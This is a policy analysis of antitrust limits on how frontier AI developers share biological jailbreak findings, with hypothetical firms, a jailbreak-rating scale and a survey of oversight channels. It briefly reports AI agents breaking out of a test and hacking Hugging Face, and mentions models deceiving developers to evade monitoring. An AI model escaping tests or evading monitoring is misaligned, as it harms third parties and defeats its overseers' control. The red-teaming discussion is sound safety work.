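| Schiff–Banks bill, July 2026 | Exchanges, and agreements to delay or limit AI | Yes | Exclusive purpose; internal controls; notice to the Justice Department before a delay |
| Business review letter or advisory opinion | None; the agency gives its view of a proposed arrangement | Only if the request does so | Company must describe the arrangement in advance; private plaintiffs can still sue |
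| Standards body | Developing standards, under the rule of reason | No | Covers standards work, so a poor fit for urgent warnings |

### How slowing down entered the argument

Coordinated delay was in the legislation before it became publicly controversial, and its supporters gave security reasons for it. Schnabel and Crane argue in Just Security that a foreign developer needs access to only one leading model to copy abilities that several have. A company that limits a new model to trusted customers therefore gains little if a competitor sells a comparable one to everyone. They also want companies to be able to give the government longer than the 30 days that a recent executive order sets for voluntary review, without falling behind their rivals.

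Anthropic had meanwhile raised the possibility of a much larger pause. In an essay on AI systems that could build their own successors, it said it would expect to slow down or temporarily stop if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) called such a joint pause perhaps the industry's most valuable safety measure, and also the form of cooperation most likely to cause antitrust trouble.

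The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. It is small if each developer chooses independently to stop and large if they sign a contract to stop. Separate contracts with a shared auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still halt another company's product. If a statute required the pause, the risk would largely disappear, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. Felstead points out that a voluntary pause needs firm commitments, checks and consequences for cheating to work, and that these features would prove to a court that an agreement existed.

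By September 2026, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the bid "moat-digging" after the business term "moat", an advantage that keeps competitors out. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for more safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so that they could agree on limits (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

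Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, though the two requests are compatible. A company that fears a race could want binding rules and, until those are in place, an exemption that lets companies agree on weaker ones. But binding rules would make much of the exemption unnecessary, so it is fair to ask which the companies are working harder to get.

The charge that an agreement among the leading companies would shield them from competition is less convincing if they only agree to wait, because that would give outsiders time to catch up. It is more convincing if they also agree on release conditions that smaller competitors cannot afford to meet. Even without such conditions, customers could lose if the leaders stopped competing to improve their products.

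Consumers had already sued four AI developers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (21 September 2026). The suit accused the companies of coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers. All except SpaceXAI belong to the Forum. The reported claim concerns the pace of development, not the exchange of jailbreaks or biological test results. Even if the July bill were law, it would offer little protection against such a claim, because it would not cover an agreement to delay made without prior notice.

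In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. But they also proposed a way to structure safety talks, so even these critics accept that competitors may have something legitimate to discuss.

The Senate and House versions of the July bill are with their chambers' judiciary committees, according to PolicySoup's legislative tracker pages *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) and *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026). The House version has nine co-sponsors, five Republicans and four Democrats, according to AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of further action on either version or of a ruling in the consumers' suit.

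### Whether uncertainty stops useful exchanges

Supporters of an exemption say that companies avoid lawful and useful cooperation because they cannot be sure it is lawful. Schnabel and Crane cite a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious company lawyers would allow little contact between ordinary staff at competing developers. They add that employees of leading developers often say the same in off-the-record meetings. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that the damage lies mostly in projects that companies narrow, postpone or never start. That is plausible, but such damage is hard to measure and easy to exaggerate, especially for companies that have other reasons to keep quiet. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

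The most specific evidence comes from Meserole, who told Congress that the Forum's members had discussed how to identify distillation but, because of antitrust concerns, had not discussed how to counter it. Meserole is an interested party, however, and the example concerns competitors copying models, where the antitrust risk is greater than for a biological jailbreak.

The Forum's members agreed to share information about CBRN capabilities without an exemption, so antitrust law did not stop them. But the agreement took a year of work with experts and lawyers, and it was deliberately narrow and covered six large firms. A small developer may not be able to afford that much legal advice. An exemption would probably help most at the edges of the present channel, where firms might share information with non-members or about suspicious users and tests of unreleased models.

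Another argument for an exemption doesn't depend on believing the companies. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group, says in the release from the Office of Sen. Jim Banks that companies free of legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". If sharing did not increase after Congress removed the risk, outsiders would have good reason to think that antitrust law had never been the main obstacle. But they would need a way to see how much the companies shared, and the bill does not provide one.

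### What a panel of antitrust experts said

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether antitrust law should give special protection to AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities. It did not ask about exchanging findings. The Chamber published the experts' answers on 17 November 2026.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most experts on a panel the Chamber chose opposed an exemption, and that many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Chamber quotes seven answers anonymously, and only one is open to an exemption, as an alternative to guidance. It describes the panel as politically diverse but gives no count of the votes. The results are a useful collection of arguments but weak evidence of what antitrust scholars in general believe.

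One expert warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought Congress might write rules that technology would soon make obsolete, whereas agencies can easily amend or withdraw guidance. The same expert objected to weighing safety against lost competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's decision against the engineers' society. A third expert preferred regulation before release over any exemption, arguing that the major developers had shown that their incentives do not keep people safe.

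The argument for guidance is persuasive, but being easy to withdraw is also a disadvantage, as the loss of the general guidelines in 2024 showed. Guidance also does not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity left companies uncertain enough that Congress passed the cyber-sharing law 20 months later. Unlike that law, the July bill has no expiry date, which would spare companies repeated lapses but make a badly drafted exemption hard to remove.

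### Which objections apply to biological findings

Much of the opposition does not apply to sharing biological findings. Sharing a jailbreak does not restrict any developer's output, so a court would not have to weigh lost competition against safety. Nor does it protect the sender from competition, since it helps competitors improve their products. Ferguson's doubts and the consumers' suit concern limits on development, but they could still make company lawyers more cautious about any contact between competitors.

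The objection that existing law is good enough applies most strongly here, because a well-edited report on a jailbreak carries so little antitrust risk. Schnabel and Crane concede that some sharing is presumably lawful already, and that the 2015 law may have done more to clarify what was allowed than to allow anything new. For biological findings, a short joint statement from the agencies, like the one on cybersecurity, would probably provide much of the benefit of a statute with less chance of abuse. A statute would also protect against private suits, which matters more for a warning about a named customer or an unreleased model than for a report on a jailbreak.

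The warning about safety standards partly applies. A shared biology test could become a barrier to competitors if the largest developers refused to release models that failed it and then pressed cloud providers or customers to require it of every developer. In the sponsors' press release, Google welcomed the bill as a way to work on standards and benchmarks as well as threat intelligence, so companies would probably test this boundary early.

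Sharing a finding about an unreleased model is the hardest kind of sharing to separate from a slowdown. The finding is most useful if it leads other developers to wait while they check their own models, but if they all wait, a court might suspect that they had agreed to. Each company could reduce that risk by recording its own reasons for waiting. A joint delay limited to a specific biological danger is easier to justify than a general pause, but it is still an agreement not to sell, and the objections to slowing down still apply.

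Congress could pass the exchange clause without the clause on delays, which would bring the bill close to the main clause of the Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft. Companies could then warn one another about a biological danger in an unreleased model, but each would have to decide alone whether to delay a release.

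## What the companies are known to have shared, and what it changed

Supporters of an antitrust exemption expect companies to share more once the law is clearer. Outsiders can't easily tell how much they share now, because the public record consists mainly of a few sentences in the Forum's announcements, along with press reports that three members exchanged information about the copying of their models.

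### The record, item by item

| Item | Made public | Biology named? | Can outsiders see it? | Published measure of its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefings on Anthropic's jailbreak findings and OpenAI's reports about malicious users | 28 March 2025 | No | Only the publications behind the briefings | No |
| Security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks | 16 February 2026 | No | No | No |
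| "Enhanced safety protocols" | 16 February 2026 | No | No | No |
| Guidance on model outputs for dual-use prompts | 16 February 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Test datasets for dual-use prompts | 16 February 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| Scale for rating jailbreaks | November 2026 | No, cyberattacks only | Yes | No |

The briefings came before the agreement took effect, and the Frontier Model Forum called them "preliminary". The Forum has not said what they added to the published work they covered, though such briefings can be useful because the people who did the work can answer questions about it.

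The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update is the main evidence that confidential sharing has taken place. It reports that the member firms "have successfully shared the covered information above", meaning the agreement's three categories. Taken literally, that includes capabilities related to CBRN threats, but the sentence could also be true if the firms had exchanged only jailbreaks and cyber threat indicators. The Forum's specific examples are security vulnerabilities, jailbreak repositories and safety protocols, and it does not connect any of them with biology.

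A large collection of jailbreaks would probably contain some that work on biological questions, since many jailbreaks work on more than one subject. The phrase "enhanced safety protocols" is harder to interpret, since it could refer to the design of a filter, the steps for reviewing an alarming account or something more routine.

In June 2026 Meserole told Congress in a footnote that the mechanism covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as cyber risks. This confirms that the firms are allowed to share information about biological threats, but not that they have done so. The best evidence that the mechanism has been of any use in biology is the work on dual-use prompts.

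### Guidance and test data for dual-use prompts

The Frontier Model Forum says the resources it developed through the agreement include "emerging practice documents for model outputs" and related datasets for testing models. Companies need guidance for requests that fall between the clearly dangerous, such as a request for a weapon recipe, and the clearly harmless, such as a question about how to store a vaccine. One example is a request for help with a virology experiment that keeps failing.

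The Forum's biological guidance is not public, but a document Anthropic published in July 2026 shows how one company approaches the same problem in cybersecurity. It sorts requests to the Claude Fable 5 model into prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Anthropic aims to block everything in the first two groups. It also blocks many low-risk dual-use requests as a "safety margin", accepting that it will refuse some harmless questions so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The Forum's guidance may or may not use similar groups.

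A shared test dataset lets companies measure how often their models answer dangerous prompts and how often they refuse legitimate ones. Suppose a dataset contains 100 dangerous prompts and 100 legitimate ones that resemble them. One model refuses 95 of the dangerous prompts and 30 of the legitimate ones, while another refuses 85 and 5. Which model is better depends on how much harm a dangerous answer could do and how much useful research the refusals prevent, which the dataset doesn't measure. But two companies can use the results to see that they have made different choices. Without a common set of prompts, both could call their safeguards strict and have no way to compare them.

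It is unclear what the member firms contributed to these resources. They may have supplied real prompts from their monitoring, or findings about which answers had proved dangerous. Or their specialists may only have used the agreement's confidentiality to speak freely while writing the guidance together. The Forum's statement that it "leveraged" the agreement fits either account. In the second case, the agreement would have produced something useful for biology without any company disclosing a test result.

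The Forum said in February that it aimed to share more about the resources later in the year, but by early December 2026 there was no public sign that it had. Even if it does, it may describe them without releasing them, since it also plans to share with selected outsiders some tools that are too sensitive to publish.

Restricted access of that kind can work for biological tests. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the Virology Capabilities Test is available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers who work on AI and biology, so researchers outside the companies can check what it measures. However, the test came from a research grant, not the 2025 agreement, so it isn't evidence that the confidential channel works.

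### Trying the jailbreak scale on biology

The framework for rating jailbreaks that Ferreira reported on in November 2026 is the only finished product on the list that is public. The confidential channel may have contributed little to it. Its four dimensions match those of a draft that Anthropic had published in July, so it probably developed from that draft. Anthropic said it was working on the draft with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives cybersecurity defenders access to advanced models. It did not mention the Forum.

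Anthropic's draft scores a jailbreak on each dimension and adds the scores to reach a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops at level 0. Reviewers may raise the calculated level, for example if the developer cannot fix the problem soon, but they may not lower it.

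Alder, the hypothetical developer that found a jailbreak that weakens its model's refusals on virology questions, could apply the draft to its own finding. In this example, the model's answers would help a beginner a lot but teach an experienced virologist nothing. The jailbreak works on most virology questions but not on questions about bacteria or chemistry. Anyone who has the text can use it, but Alder's specialists took months to find it and have told nobody outside the company.

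| Dimension | What raises the score in the cyber draft | Alder's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output takes an attacker well beyond existing tools | Large for beginners, none for experts |
| Breadth | The same technique works on many different tasks | Moderate |
| Ease of weaponization | Little effort or skill with AI models is needed to turn the technique into an attack | High if it means using the jailbreak, low if it means completing an attack |
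| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | Very low |

Alder's result would depend mostly on capability gain, a dimension whose cyber wording suits biology poorly. The top score goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level output or significantly speed up experts. One of the draft's questions is whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices". Alder's finding could be rated as minor on a biological scale that gave novices so little weight, even if it crossed the danger threshold the Forum's members use.

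"Weaponization" also needs a different definition for biology. In a cyberattack, a model can often write and run the program itself, so the draft can treat skill at using the model as the main obstacle. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and laboratory work. A biological scale would have to rate the difficulty of using the jailbreak separately from the difficulty of acting on the answers, because a combined rating would make almost every biological jailbreak look hard to exploit.

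Breadth is easier to apply to biology. Anthropic notes that when causing harm takes several steps, a broad technique is more likely to cover all of them. Causing harm with a biological weapon does take several steps. The draft also gives a jailbreak a lower capability score if it produces many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones. That rule would make sense for virology too, since a beginner often can't recognise a bad answer.

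Measuring capability gain against a baseline of existing tools makes sense for software, because defenders can repair a known flaw, but it creates a problem for biology. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score zero for capability gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. But if another company's model already answers Alder's virology questions, the danger remains. A biological scale with this rule would rate Alder's jailbreak as harmless because a competitor's safeguards were worse, and the competitor could use Alder's jailbreak to justify the same rating for its own.

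Under the draft, a technique scores zero on discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Alder's score could therefore jump as soon as the text leaked, even though the model and the jailbreak had not changed. Alder should rate the finding both as a secret and as if it were public, and use the higher score to decide how quickly to repair its model.

A common scale would still be useful because Birch, the competitor that receives Alder's report, could tell at once whether to call in staff over a weekend. There was no public sign of a scale for biological threats by early December 2026.

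### The claim of "concrete" improvements

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said the shared information had "supported firms' efforts" to improve their models' safety and security. By May it had made the stronger claim that the information had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives an example of an improvement or says how many of the six firms made one.

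It would help outsiders judge the claim to know how many items the firms shared, how many firms contributed and how long recipients took to fix the problems they learned about. The Forum gives none of these figures in the February update, the May brief, its annual report or Meserole's testimony. Its slides for a May presentation at the National Institute of Standards and Technology list only the categories.

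Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing worked. *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described the details of implementation and use as unclear. Both accounts predate the February update, which showed that the firms had used the channel but not how much.

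The Forum has a reasonable argument against counting items. Meserole urged Congress to "focus on signal rather than volume", and one report of a serious jailbreak is worth more than hundreds of trivial ones. If the Forum published a total, firms might also send trivial reports to raise it. That objection doesn't apply to counting the firms that contribute or measuring how long they take to make repairs.

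Companies could measure an improvement without revealing anything dangerous. Suppose Birch receives 40 jailbreaks and finds that 15 work on its model. After it retrains the model, 2 still work. Birch would have fixed most of the reported problems, but the model might not be much safer, because it might have learned to refuse those exact texts while still answering slightly different versions. To check, Birch could set aside some variants before retraining and test the model on them afterwards.

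Even a good result on the variants would not show how much the channel helped, because Birch might have found the same weaknesses in its own tests a month later. Birch could estimate the channel's contribution by recording which of the 15 weaknesses in the report its staff already knew about. If they had known about 12, they would have learned of only 3 from the report. The Forum could combine these figures from all six firms so that readers could not tell whose model had failed, but it has not said whether it collects them.

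### Why a firm might hold back

Sharing a finding creates a collective action problem. Felstead quotes a 2019 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues that defines this as a situation in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each believes it is better off not doing so. The paper discusses a race to cut corners on safety, but the problem also arises when companies exchange findings.

Suppose a firm that sends a report loses 3 units in staff time and the embarrassment of admitting a weakness, while each of the other five firms gains 2 units. If all six firms send one report, each gains 10 units from the others' reports and loses 3 on its own, for a net gain of 7. A firm that stays silent while the others share keeps the full 10. If every firm stays silent for this reason, none gains anything.

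Reciprocity, the remedy that Kolt and colleagues proposed, could help. If the other five stopped sharing with a firm that withheld its findings, that firm would save 3 units once and then lose 7 in every later round. But they would first have to notice the withholding, and they can't easily tell whether a firm that sends no reports is hiding its findings or has tested its models badly and found nothing.

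A sender may also benefit directly, because governments would probably restrict all the leading developers if terrorists used one company's model to help build a biological weapon. If preventing this is worth 4 units to the sender, it should send the report even if it never receives one in return. Companies therefore have the strongest selfish reason to share findings that could prevent a catastrophe.

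Those findings may also be the riskiest for a company to disclose. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that an alleged jailbreak, limited to cyber tasks, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch. Anthropic later restored the model. Any company selling a new product therefore has reason to fear word of a jailbreak spreading beyond the people who need to fix it.

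Better safeguards can also win customers, so developers have a different reason to keep them secret. A developer can share the jailbreaks that its filter blocks without revealing the filter's design. Commercial interests alone should make companies most willing to share published work, repaired flaws and information about adversaries they have in common, and least willing to share current weaknesses and their best defences.

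The public record fits this prediction fairly well. The first briefings used published work, and the reported exchanges about model copying served a commercial interest the firms share. The jailbreak collections are harder to classify because the Forum hasn't said whether they contained jailbreaks that still worked. The "enhanced safety protocols" may count against the prediction if they included defences that gave their owner an advantage. All this is weak evidence because the Forum chooses what to announce and would be least likely to announce the most sensitive exchanges.

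### Uneven safeguards after sixteen months

Another way to look for an effect is to compare the members' models. If the firms were sharing useful information and acting on it, their safeguards should gradually become more alike, or at least the weakest should improve. In July 2026, sixteen months after the agreement, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. It tested four models under the same conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

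The safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 were each broken for less than $300. xAI does not belong to the Forum, but Google helped found it. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that other developers already used in their products.

This counts somewhat against the claim of improvements "across member firms", but doesn't refute it. Google may have improved its safeguards and still been behind the other companies. Its model was also somewhat older, since Meserole's testimony lists Gemini 3.1 among the leading models at the beginning of 2026, alongside predecessors of the Anthropic and OpenAI models that FAR.AI tested. One model from each company is a small sample, and the overall result for chemical, biological and cyber misuse may hide differences between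 the three kinds of misuse.

The result suggests that a shortage of secret information was not Google's main problem. AI Frontiers describes research, possibly the same tests, that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks (ones that work on many kinds of harmful request) in two of four frontier models. The researchers combined simple techniques that were already public. A company can test its model against public techniques without a confidential warning. Such a warning is also of little use unless the company spends the money needed to act on it and accepts that its model will refuse more requests.

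Newer results show that members still differ. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports the chance that a single attempt will break a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the tracker put that chance for chemical weapons at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the Gemini figure was 6.2%. FAR.AI's cost estimates measure something different, so the two sets of results cannot be compared to determine whether Google improved between July and November.

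If a series of such tests over several years showed that members' safeguards improved faster than non-members', that would be some evidence that the channel helps. But the members are among the richest developers and had to show a record of safety work before they could join, so they might have improved faster anyway. A more convincing study would check whether members became resistant to specific jailbreaks soon after one member reported them. Only the Forum and its members have the dates needed to do that.

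### Exchanges between two companies

Felstead argues that companies can cooperate more deeply on technical work and make firmer commitments by dealing with each other directly than through an intermediary such as the Forum. They could, for example, test each other's models, tell each other about incidents and near misses, or lend each other computing power for safety tests. Felstead cites the 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

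OpenAI calls the exercise a pilot "alignment evaluation" in the title of its account. Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, including whether it will go along with a user's harmful requests, some of which may concern biological weapons. An uplift study would instead measure how much the model helps a beginner with laboratory work. Felstead doesn't describe the exercise as covering biology. It is therefore a precedent for how two companies might exchange biological findings, but not evidence that they have done so.

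The companies had less temptation to hold back in this exercise than in the Forum's channel. With only two participants, each would notice at once if the other did no work. In return for its work, each had its own models examined by a competitor's specialists. OpenAI also published findings, so outsiders could see that the exchange had happened and learn from it. The drawback is that two companies can exchange unpublished details without helping the other four members or anyone outside the Forum.

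A biological version would be harder to arrange. If Alder ran its private virology test on Birch's model, the questions would normally pass through Birch's computers, where Birch's staff could read them and later train a model to do well on them. If Alder gave Birch the test to run, Alder would lose control of the questions altogether. The companies could ask a trusted third party to run the test on both models and report only the scores, but then neither company would see the individual answers that might explain why a safeguard had failed.

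## What governments, evaluators and the public can see

A warning from a competitor helps the public only if the company receiving it acts on it. Outsiders can hardly check whether the Forum's members act on such warnings, because the evidence is in the companies' own files.

Suppose that in March 2027 Alder, the invented developer from earlier examples, sends the other member firms a new jailbreak that gets Alder's model to give beginners real help with a dangerous virology procedure. Safety staff at Birch, the invented competitor, try it on a Birch model already on sale and find that it works there too, though nobody has been hurt. A repair would make the model refuse more questions from paying biologists, so Birch's managers decide to put it off until the next model, due in September.

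An overseer would have to learn both that Birch's model has the weakness and that Birch has known about it since March. A good tester could find the weakness without Birch's help, but it is much harder to discover that Birch knew, because the only evidence is messages and test results held by Birch, Alder and perhaps the Forum.

Alder is the outsider most likely to notice that the jailbreak still works in May, because it could try it on Birch's public model. Alder could presumably take its own finding to a government agency, but it would be reporting a competitor, and Birch might respond by sharing less with Alder.

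The table shows what other overseers would receive. Its last column is an inference from the rules.

| Overseer | What reaches the overseer | When | Secret? | Would Alder's warning count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government testers | Models that companies agree to submit | Often before release | Mostly | Only if Birch mentions it |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Incidents within 15 days; summaries usually every three months | Yes, apart from a yearly anonymised report | No, unless serious harm follows |
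| New York's AI office | Critical safety incidents | Within 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | Exempt from public records law | No, unless serious harm follows |
| EU AI Office | Safety frameworks; serious incidents | Incidents "without undue delay" | Mostly | Not as an incident |
| Evaluators inside a company | What the company agrees to show them | As agreed | They publish, with redactions | Only if Birch may show it to them |
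| California's attorney general, through a whistleblower | What the employee discloses | At any time | Yes, apart from a yearly anonymised report | Yes, if the employee reasonably sees a substantial danger |
| Courts | Documents relevant to a lawsuit | After someone sues | Often in part | Yes, as evidence of what Birch knew |

### Government testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests some frontier models. Some people planning an industry standards body think CAISI may lack the resources to keep up with the models, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information.

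On 1 August 2026, the White House also completed a voluntary framework for reviewing certain powerful models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that by early September the White House had previewed the framework only to a selected group of technology companies. Outsiders have no way to know whether the White House asks companies, as part of the review, what their competitors have told them.

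The British government's AI Security Institute also depends on the companies' cooperation. Kolt and colleagues cite some developers' promise to give British officials "early or priority access" to models for safety research. Testers can use this access to look for weaknesses in the models, but not to read the companies' correspondence.

Testing before release would also come at the wrong time here, because Birch's model was already on sale when the warning arrived. If testers found the jailbreak in the September model, they would tell Birch to fix it, but they would have no particular reason to suspect that Birch had known about it since March.

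### State incident laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company must report any "critical safety incident" involving its own models to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

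The act covers four kinds of incident. The one that best fits biology is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come true. Two others require death or bodily injury, after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or after people lose control of the model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

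The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The possible causes include expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon. Birch's weakness might well be such a risk, but the act doesn't require Birch to report it until harm results. The act also sets a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent danger to life, but this applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident.

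The definition is stricter in one respect than the draft scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic published in July. It excludes only information that people can get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a general-purpose AI model. Birch therefore could not excuse its model by pointing out that a competitor's model answers the same questions.

A group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. California said that this did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If the threshold excludes a real intrusion into another company's systems, it also excludes a competitor's warning about what might happen.

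Other parts of SB 53 could still apply to Birch. When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. It must also follow its own published safety framework and may not make materially misleading statements about these risks. The act allows a defence for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If Birch announced in April that its biology safeguards were working well, Alder's message and Birch's own test would make that defence hard to argue.

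However, these rules work best against a company that has investigated. Birch tested the jailbreak, so it has a result that contradicts any reassuring statement. A company that left Alder's message unread would have no result to summarise and could more easily say it had believed its safeguards were sound. The law may therefore give a careless company a small reason not to investigate.

Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This requirement isn't relevant to Alder's warning, which concerns a model that Birch sells to the public.

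Little of this material reaches the public. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report of anonymised, combined information about incidents. Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed. They must also keep the originals for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

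New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It defines catastrophic risk much as California's law does, and its reports are also exempt from public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Officials would learn of a disaster sooner under the shorter deadline, but they still would not receive Alder's warning. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

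New York is still building the staff to enforce its law. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the oversight office's first full-time hire in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026), and the state's attorney general set up an enforcement unit on 17 November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has also enacted a law with incident reporting, which starts in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports this general approach, on the grounds that detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology.

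States could also pool the safety reports they receive. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes doing this through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Pooling would help officials spot similar incidents at different companies, but only if somebody had reported them.

California may widen its rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California needs to make sure companies report enough about serious incidents. (One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.) On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended wider incident reporting, compulsory independent testing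 and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). His announcement did not define the wider duty to report. A rule that covered confirmed weaknesses as well as harm would apply to Birch.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the European Commission's AI Office. As in California, an incident must have caused harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health, so Alder's warning would not count.

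The European law also goes further by requiring these companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, including help with biological weapons. If Birch confirms a serious weakness and leaves it in place for six months, it may break that duty even if nobody is hurt. The Commission can demand documents to check compliance, and under the Act's original timetable its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026. It could ask Birch for every biological warning it had received from a competitor, though the AI Office would first have to think of doing so. A confidentiality contract with Alder would probably not excuse Birch from answering.

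Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice. Signatories must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets set criteria, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Meta declined to sign the code in July 2025, but the Act still applies to it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In autumn 2026 two member firms gave outside evaluators much more access than before. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. These evaluators publish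 independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Someone working inside Birch on these terms might hear about the postponed repair in a meeting or find the March test result. This improves on testing a finished model from outside, because the evaluator can see what the company knew. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks. But bank examiners have legal powers and the backing of a public agency, while METR's staff depend on the company's continued consent.

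Neither company has said publicly that this access includes material received through the Forum. Anthropic can show its own files to METR, but a jailbreak shared by Microsoft or Google would come with confidentiality terms that Anthropic cannot waive alone. A company could argue that the permitted use for safety research covers such access, since it mentions independent evaluations. A cautious lawyer might read the phrase more narrowly, as letting a company use a competitor's report to build better tests for evaluators but not show them the report. The member firms could settle the question with a short amendment.

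The access also covers only two of the six firms, and biology may fall outside an evaluator's scope or expertise. The Governor of California has signed two laws that could eventually make outside review more common. According to the governor, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems' safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In Birch's case, it would matter a good deal whether these auditors may see warnings from competitors.

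### Whistleblowers and courts

An authority is most likely to learn about Birch's delay before anyone is hurt if an employee reports it. SB 53 bars developers from making or enforcing contracts that prevent certain employees from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, even if no harm has occurred. The 2025 agreement is a contract, so under the act's plain wording Birch could not use it to silence these employees.

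The act protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Birch's safety staff would qualify. A sales manager who heard about the decision would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which is better suited to reporting a crime or a broken rule than to reporting a danger that may be legal. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who is eligible.

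People outside Birch have less legal protection. The Forum's staff may know which firms received the jailbreak, but they do not work for a developer. The act protects Alder's safety staff if they report Alder, but probably not if they report Birch. It also gives no protection for going to a journalist.

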